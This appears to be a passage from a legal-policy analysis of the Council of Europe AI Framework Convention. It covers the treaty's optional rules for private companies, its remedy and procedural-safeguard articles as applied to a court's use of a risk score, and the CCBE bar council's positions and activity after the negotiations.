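The main argument for leaving Parties a choice is that they regulate companies in different ways. Some prefer a general statute on AI, while others use separate rules for banking, health or employment and leave much to regulators and courts. A treaty that required every Party to apply the same chapters to all companies could force some to rebuild their law or, more likely, keep them from joining.

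This was a real concern because eleven non-member states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in CAI's negotiations as observers. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova argues that the treaty must be understood in the context of its negotiation at the Council of Europe, and that this context affected how it covers public authorities and private actors.

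There are also reasons of principle for stricter rules on public authorities than on companies. Human rights treaties place their duties on states, and a person can often change banks but cannot choose another welfare office or police force. These reasons do not explain why a treaty should leave the rules for companies so open.

The United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. The clause may have made that easier, though no one can know whether they would have refused a stricter text.

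### The objections

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, gave an opinion on the finished draft. PACE's *Request for an opinion* (2024) contains the text that the Committee of Ministers sent it in March. PACE "warmly" welcomed the draft, but said it had always considered that a binding treaty should cover private actors. It had earlier asked for an instrument addressed to all stakeholders and covering the whole life of an AI system.

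PACE also regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP, one of the more active observers in CAI, called the result a potentially significant loophole. PACE's objection is hard to dismiss as outside lobbying, since PACE is one of the Council of Europe's own institutions. But the Committee of Ministers had asked only for an opinion, and adopted the treaty in May with the clause in place.

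The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had two officials on the list for the March plenary. In a statement issued as that meeting opened, it criticised the draft's general wording and the prospect of limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. CAI was still negotiating the text at that point, and the final clause does require Parties to take some action on companies that don't act for public authorities.

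Civil society groups had made the underlying argument since 2022. ALLAI told CAI that the power of private actors rivals that of public ones in many areas, "especially in AI", and that banning a practice only for governments could concentrate even more power in large technology firms. The ICJ cited a non-binding 2020 recommendation in which the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers had already asked states to provide remedies for violations involving algorithms, whether they come from the public or the private sector.

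The critics are right that the treaty guarantees less to a rejected borrower than to a welfare claimant, even if both lose the same amount of money for the same bad reason. The size of the gap depends on which "other appropriate measures" a Party takes. A Party with strong consumer and equality law could protect the borrower better than one that declares the treaty's chapters applicable to private companies but enforces them badly.

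Companies also followed the talks. After the January 2023 plenary, the International Chamber of Commerce planned to share the draft with its members as it developed and to discuss their concerns (ICC, 2023). Meta and Microsoft each had people at the January, February and June 2023 plenaries, but neither is on the participant lists from October onwards. Their absence does not show that they lost interest or influence, because large companies can also speak directly to governments.

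### Article 3 and the CCBE's 2021 answers

Parts of Article 3 fit the views in the CCBE's earlier answers to CAHAI, though those answers do not show what it thought of the finished clause. The CCBE had put three sectors first: justice, law enforcement and border control. These are mainly the work of public authorities, to which every Party must apply the treaty. The treaty fully covers an AI tool in a civil court, even if a private contractor runs it. Protection is less certain at the border and in policing, because a government may say that a particular system serves national security.

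The option to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies is much closer to what the CCBE wanted. A Party that relied on voluntary codes or merely listed its current statutes would be taking an approach the CCBE had rejected as insufficient. The CCBE had also wanted public authorities to be able to inspect the code behind both private and public systems, which the Convention does not require.

Given its answer on transparency, the CCBE could have accepted a treaty with two levels of duty without contradicting itself, as long as the lower level was still legally binding.

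The clearest change during the negotiations was the removal of a ban on social scoring. In October 2021 the CCBE had asked the EU to extend its own proposed ban on the practice to private companies. The first draft of the treaty prohibited the use of social scoring to determine access to essential services, and ALLAI's comments indicate that this ban, unlike the draft's other two, was not limited to public authorities. Malta thought that such bans had no place in a treaty about technology. The adopted Convention prohibits no particular practice. Under Article 16, each Party assesses for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

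## Remedies in the adopted treaty, and the CCBE's use of it since 2024

Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention set out what each Party must do for people whose human rights an AI system affects. Both are short, and much of their practical meaning depends on the Parties' choices.

### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which CAI finished in March 2024, requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI. Each Party has this duty only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and fulfils it within its own legal system. The article therefore mostly extends existing duties to AI. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which sets out the drafters' intentions but does not bind the Parties, confirms that no provision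 is meant to create new human rights. It adds that an effective remedy must be able to put the situation itself right, and that an accessible one must have enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person concerned.

More specifically, the second half of Article 14 requires each Party to ensure that relevant information is documented about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and about how those systems are used. This information must go to bodies with the authority to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. It must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" and, in some cases, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The drafters included these duties because people often do not know that an AI system has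 affected them, or know too little about it to object.

The words "significantly" and "substantially" limit these duties. Each Party judges whether a system has a significant effect and defines "substantially informed", as long as it respects human rights law. It may also restrict disclosure for reasons such as public order or security. This flexibility makes sense for a spam filter but is more worrying when a government decides whether its own police software meets the threshold.

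The competent authority may be the body that oversees compliance with the Convention. The Council of Europe adds that public interest organisations may sometimes be able to complain if national law allows it. That could help when a system harms many people slightly and none of them has enough reason to act alone.

When an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights, Article 15 requires that they still have the procedural guarantees that international and national law give them. According to the commentary, if a system makes or substantially informs a decision with such an effect, these guarantees should include human oversight, for instance review by a person before or after the decision. The reviewer should have the competence, training and authority to do the job. In 2021 the CCBE had fully supported a right to demand human review, but only the commentary mentions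 such a review.

Article 15 also says that Parties must "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice, but a system whose use is obvious would not, nor would a police operation that a notice would undermine. The rule covers only interaction, so it does not help people whom a system scores in the background. The CCBE had been more concerned about these people, and in 2021 it was firmer about disclosing AI's part in decisions than in conversations.

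Neither article covers compensation for ordinary damage, which depends on national or EU liability law. Article 9 requires Parties to ensure accountability for AI's adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters say that this may include civil or criminal liability and that it should be possible to trace actions to particular people or organisations. But the treaty does not cover strict liability, the burden of proof or producers' defences, on which the CCBE had wanted CAHAI to act.

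### Courts and oversight bodies

The Convention has no article on AI in the courts. The closest is Article 5, which requires each Party to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including judicial independence and access to justice. The Council of Europe explains that a careful look at the risks should come before any use of AI in these sensitive contexts, along with appropriate rules and safeguards. The CCBE had likewise asked for rules to be in place before courts introduced AI tools, but the drafters did not say what such rules should contain.

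Judicial independence can also work against a defendant, because the drafters list it with trade secrets, privacy and national security among the interests that may conflict with disclosing information about an AI system. A court could argue that revealing how a judge used a risk score would intrude on the judge's deliberations. The defence could reply that relying on undisclosed software makes the judge less independent of the company that wrote it. Under the treaty, Parties are to balance such interests and decide the result themselves.

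Article 26 requires each Party to have effective mechanisms for overseeing compliance. A Party can assign oversight to an existing body, such as a data protection authority, or create a new one. The body must act independently and impartially, with sufficient powers, expertise and resources, but the drafters accept a unit inside a government department if it is distant enough from the officials it supervises. They do not discuss who should supervise AI in courts, where an outside inspector could threaten judicial independence.

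### A detention decision and a risk score

Suppose the police arrest a man for burglary, and the prosecutor asks a judge to keep him in custody until his trial. A company has supplied the court with a program that estimates how likely defendants are to fail to appear, and the program rates him 8 out of 10. The judge considers the score and the man's record of one missed hearing, and orders his detention.

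The Convention covers this case whatever the Party has declared about private companies, because a court is a public authority. Ordinary criminal prosecutions are within the treaty's scope unless national security is at stake. The Party would also find it hard to deny that a system helping to decide whether someone goes to jail can significantly affect human rights.

It is less clear whether the score "substantially informed" the decision, since the judge may say that the missed hearing was enough by itself. If national law requires the score to have changed the outcome, the defendant may have no right under Article 14 to information with which to contest the decision. He probably has that right if the score only needs to have been a real part of the judge's reasoning. This reading fits the wording better, because something can inform a decision without determining it, but a Party could try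 to defend the stricter one.

The defendant must also find out that the score exists. He never interacted with the program, so the notice rule in Article 15 does not apply. Under Article 14, he should receive the information where appropriate. That seems clearly appropriate for a man in custody, but the treaty does not say who should tell him or when.

If his lawyer does learn of the score, she will want to know what went into it and how often the program is wrong. The Council of Europe calls explanations "particularly crucial" in areas such as criminal justice, and suggests that one could be a list of the factors the system considers. Such a list might help her discover that a clerk had entered another man's missed hearing. But to find out whether the program overestimates the risk for people from her client's neighbourhood, she would need test results, which the company might claim are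 confidential.

She then needs a court that can order his release. A complaint to a supervisory authority might lead to a better program next year, but an effective remedy has to put his present situation right. The Convention does not create such a court or set a deadline for its decision, so he depends on national procedure and on other human rights treaties.

### The treaty and the CCBE's five safeguards

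None of the five safeguards that the CCBE requested for the courts is in the treaty in the form the CCBE gave it.

| The CCBE's request in 2021 | What the Convention requires | What it leaves to national law |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can tell which elements of a case come from an AI tool, before the judgment and in it | Information for affected people about systems that could significantly affect human rights, where appropriate | When the parties learn of the tool, and whether the judgment must mention it |
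| Judges delegate no part of a decision, and everyone has a right to a human judge | No such rule, though existing procedural guarantees must remain effective | Whether an AI system may decide all or part of a case |
| The parties can check a tool's data and reasoning | Adequate transparency, and enough information to contest a decision | How much to disclose, and what to do with a result nobody can explain |
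| Both sides have time to contest an AI result before deliberation | An effective possibility to complain, and information with which to contest the decision | Whether they can object before the judge decides or only on appeal |
| Courts use only tools whose neutrality somebody can guarantee and verify | Measures on equality, reliability and risk, with testing where appropriate | Which test a tool must pass, and who applies it |

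The right to a human judge is the clearest omission. A Party could let a program decide small civil claims, offer a judge's review to anyone who asked, and argue that it had met Article 15. The CCBE's rule would forbid this. A lawyer could try to base a right to a human judge on Article 7, which requires respect for human dignity, because the drafters say that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points". But that principle is broad, and the other side could answer that human review protects dignity well enough.

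The CCBE, unlike the drafters, also wanted courts to disregard results that nobody can explain. The Council of Europe accepts that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached an outcome, and treats transparency as a question of degree. A court could therefore keep an unexplained result in the file without necessarily breaching the treaty.

The drafters covered neutrality in more detail than the CCBE had. Their commentary says that bias can come from developers, the underlying model, training data or the way people use a system. It also describes automation bias, in which people approve a machine's output without questioning it, much as the CCBE feared judges might. Article 16 adds continuing risk assessment and, where appropriate, testing before first use, which may involve independent auditors. These measures do not guarantee neutrality, but they may be more useful to a court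 than the CCBE's request, which named no test.

Article 22 preserves a Party's freedom to give wider protection than the treaty does, and the preamble allows for later instruments on specific issues. A protocol on AI in the courts would be one such instrument.

### The right to a fair trial

One reply to these criticisms is that the AI treaty did not need to create a right to a human judge, because human rights law already guarantees a fair trial. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Article 5 lets a detained person ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. Both apply to the man in the example whether or not a program scored him, and the AI treaty leaves them intact. A court in Strasbourg also enforces them, while the AI treaty has no court of its own. A special rule for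 AI might even do harm if governments used it to argue that the general right had never covered the problem.

This answer works well for the most extreme case, because it is hard to imagine the European Court of Human Rights accepting a program as the tribunal in a criminal trial. The answer is weaker on the CCBE's more practical requests. A general right to respond to evidence does not specify when a court must disclose a risk score, and a defendant cannot use that right against a score he does not know exists. Judges can develop such rules case by case, but some people will spend time in custody before they do.

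The reply also depends on the country. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed the AI treaty but are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Their own laws and other human rights treaties protect fair trials, but a defendant there cannot take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

Articles 14 and 15 do not yet bind anyone, because the Convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Ten signed on the day the Convention opened for signature in September 2024, eight more by the end of 2025, and three in 2026. The latest was Albania, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

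The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. It signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which is listed separately as a signatory, but its ratification counts only once, so four more are needed. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe members, but none of them had ratified in the two years after signing began.

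Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU had made declarations under the private-sector clause:

- Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- The EU made the same choice when it ratified. It will apply these chapters through the AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, and it noted that other EU law may contribute.
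- Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

Norway and the EU chose the option closer to the CCBE's 2021 answers. If a lender's AI system rejects a borrower in the EU, whether she gets the information and the route to complain that Article 14 describes now depends largely on the AI Act and other EU law. A borrower in Ukraine learns less from her government's declaration, which mostly repeats the treaty's wording and names no measures. The Council of Europe says such measures may be voluntary, though it expects these Parties' approaches to develop over time.

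The other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, had not declared a choice. They can wait until they ratify.

### The CCBE after the negotiations

CAI held four more plenaries between September 2024 and November 2025, and the CCBE is now an observer in CAI's successor, CDNET. But the CCBE's public campaigning was for a different Council of Europe treaty, the convention on the protection of lawyers.

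In the CCBE's annual report for 2024, CCBE president Pierre-Dominique Schupp called the year a milestone because the Council of Europe had finished its work on the lawyers' convention. Schupp's foreword does not mention the AI Convention, which dates from the same year, and none of the report's five main highlights is about it.

The contrast was sharper in 2025. The CCBE's *Annual Report 2025* describes more than 30 interventions at events to promote the lawyers' convention, which 24 countries had signed by December. On 2 October, the CCBE published a statement calling for the convention to be signed and ratified quickly. The report lists no such statement on the AI Convention among the year's publications. It lists five texts on IT law: guidelines on cloud computing, a guide to generative AI, and submissions on the EU's digital justice strategy, its planned cloud and AI law, and the AI Act's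 rules for high-risk systems.

The guide to generative AI has the same date as the statement on the lawyers' convention. It advises bars and lawyers on using these tools while respecting duties such as confidentiality, independence, competence and openness with clients. These are mainly professional duties, while the Convention's obligations fall on states. Following the guide will help a lawyer protect her clients' files, but she will not learn from it whether the court has used a risk score against a client.

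The CCBE continued to work on the issues behind the treaty. In an April 2025 statement on the rule of law, it said that reforms involving AI in the justice system must rest on legal safeguards, equality and professional secrecy. Its private law committee reviewed developments in AI and civil liability. Its conference in the European Parliament in October 2025 included a panel on fundamental rights in digital justice, and the speakers included an official from the Council of Europe's working group on cyberjustice and AI.

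The International Bar Association endorsed the AI treaty in October 2024, a month after it opened for signature. The CCBE may have seen less reason to campaign for the AI treaty than for the lawyers' convention, which it had proposed itself. Its members could also ask their own governments to sign the lawyers' convention, whereas the EU signed the AI treaty for all 27 of its states. These reasons explain only part of the difference, because in October 2025 the CCBE urged the EU institutions, as well as the member states, to approve the lawyers' convention. The EU did not ratify the AI treaty until seven months later, so the CCBE could have asked the EU to approve both.
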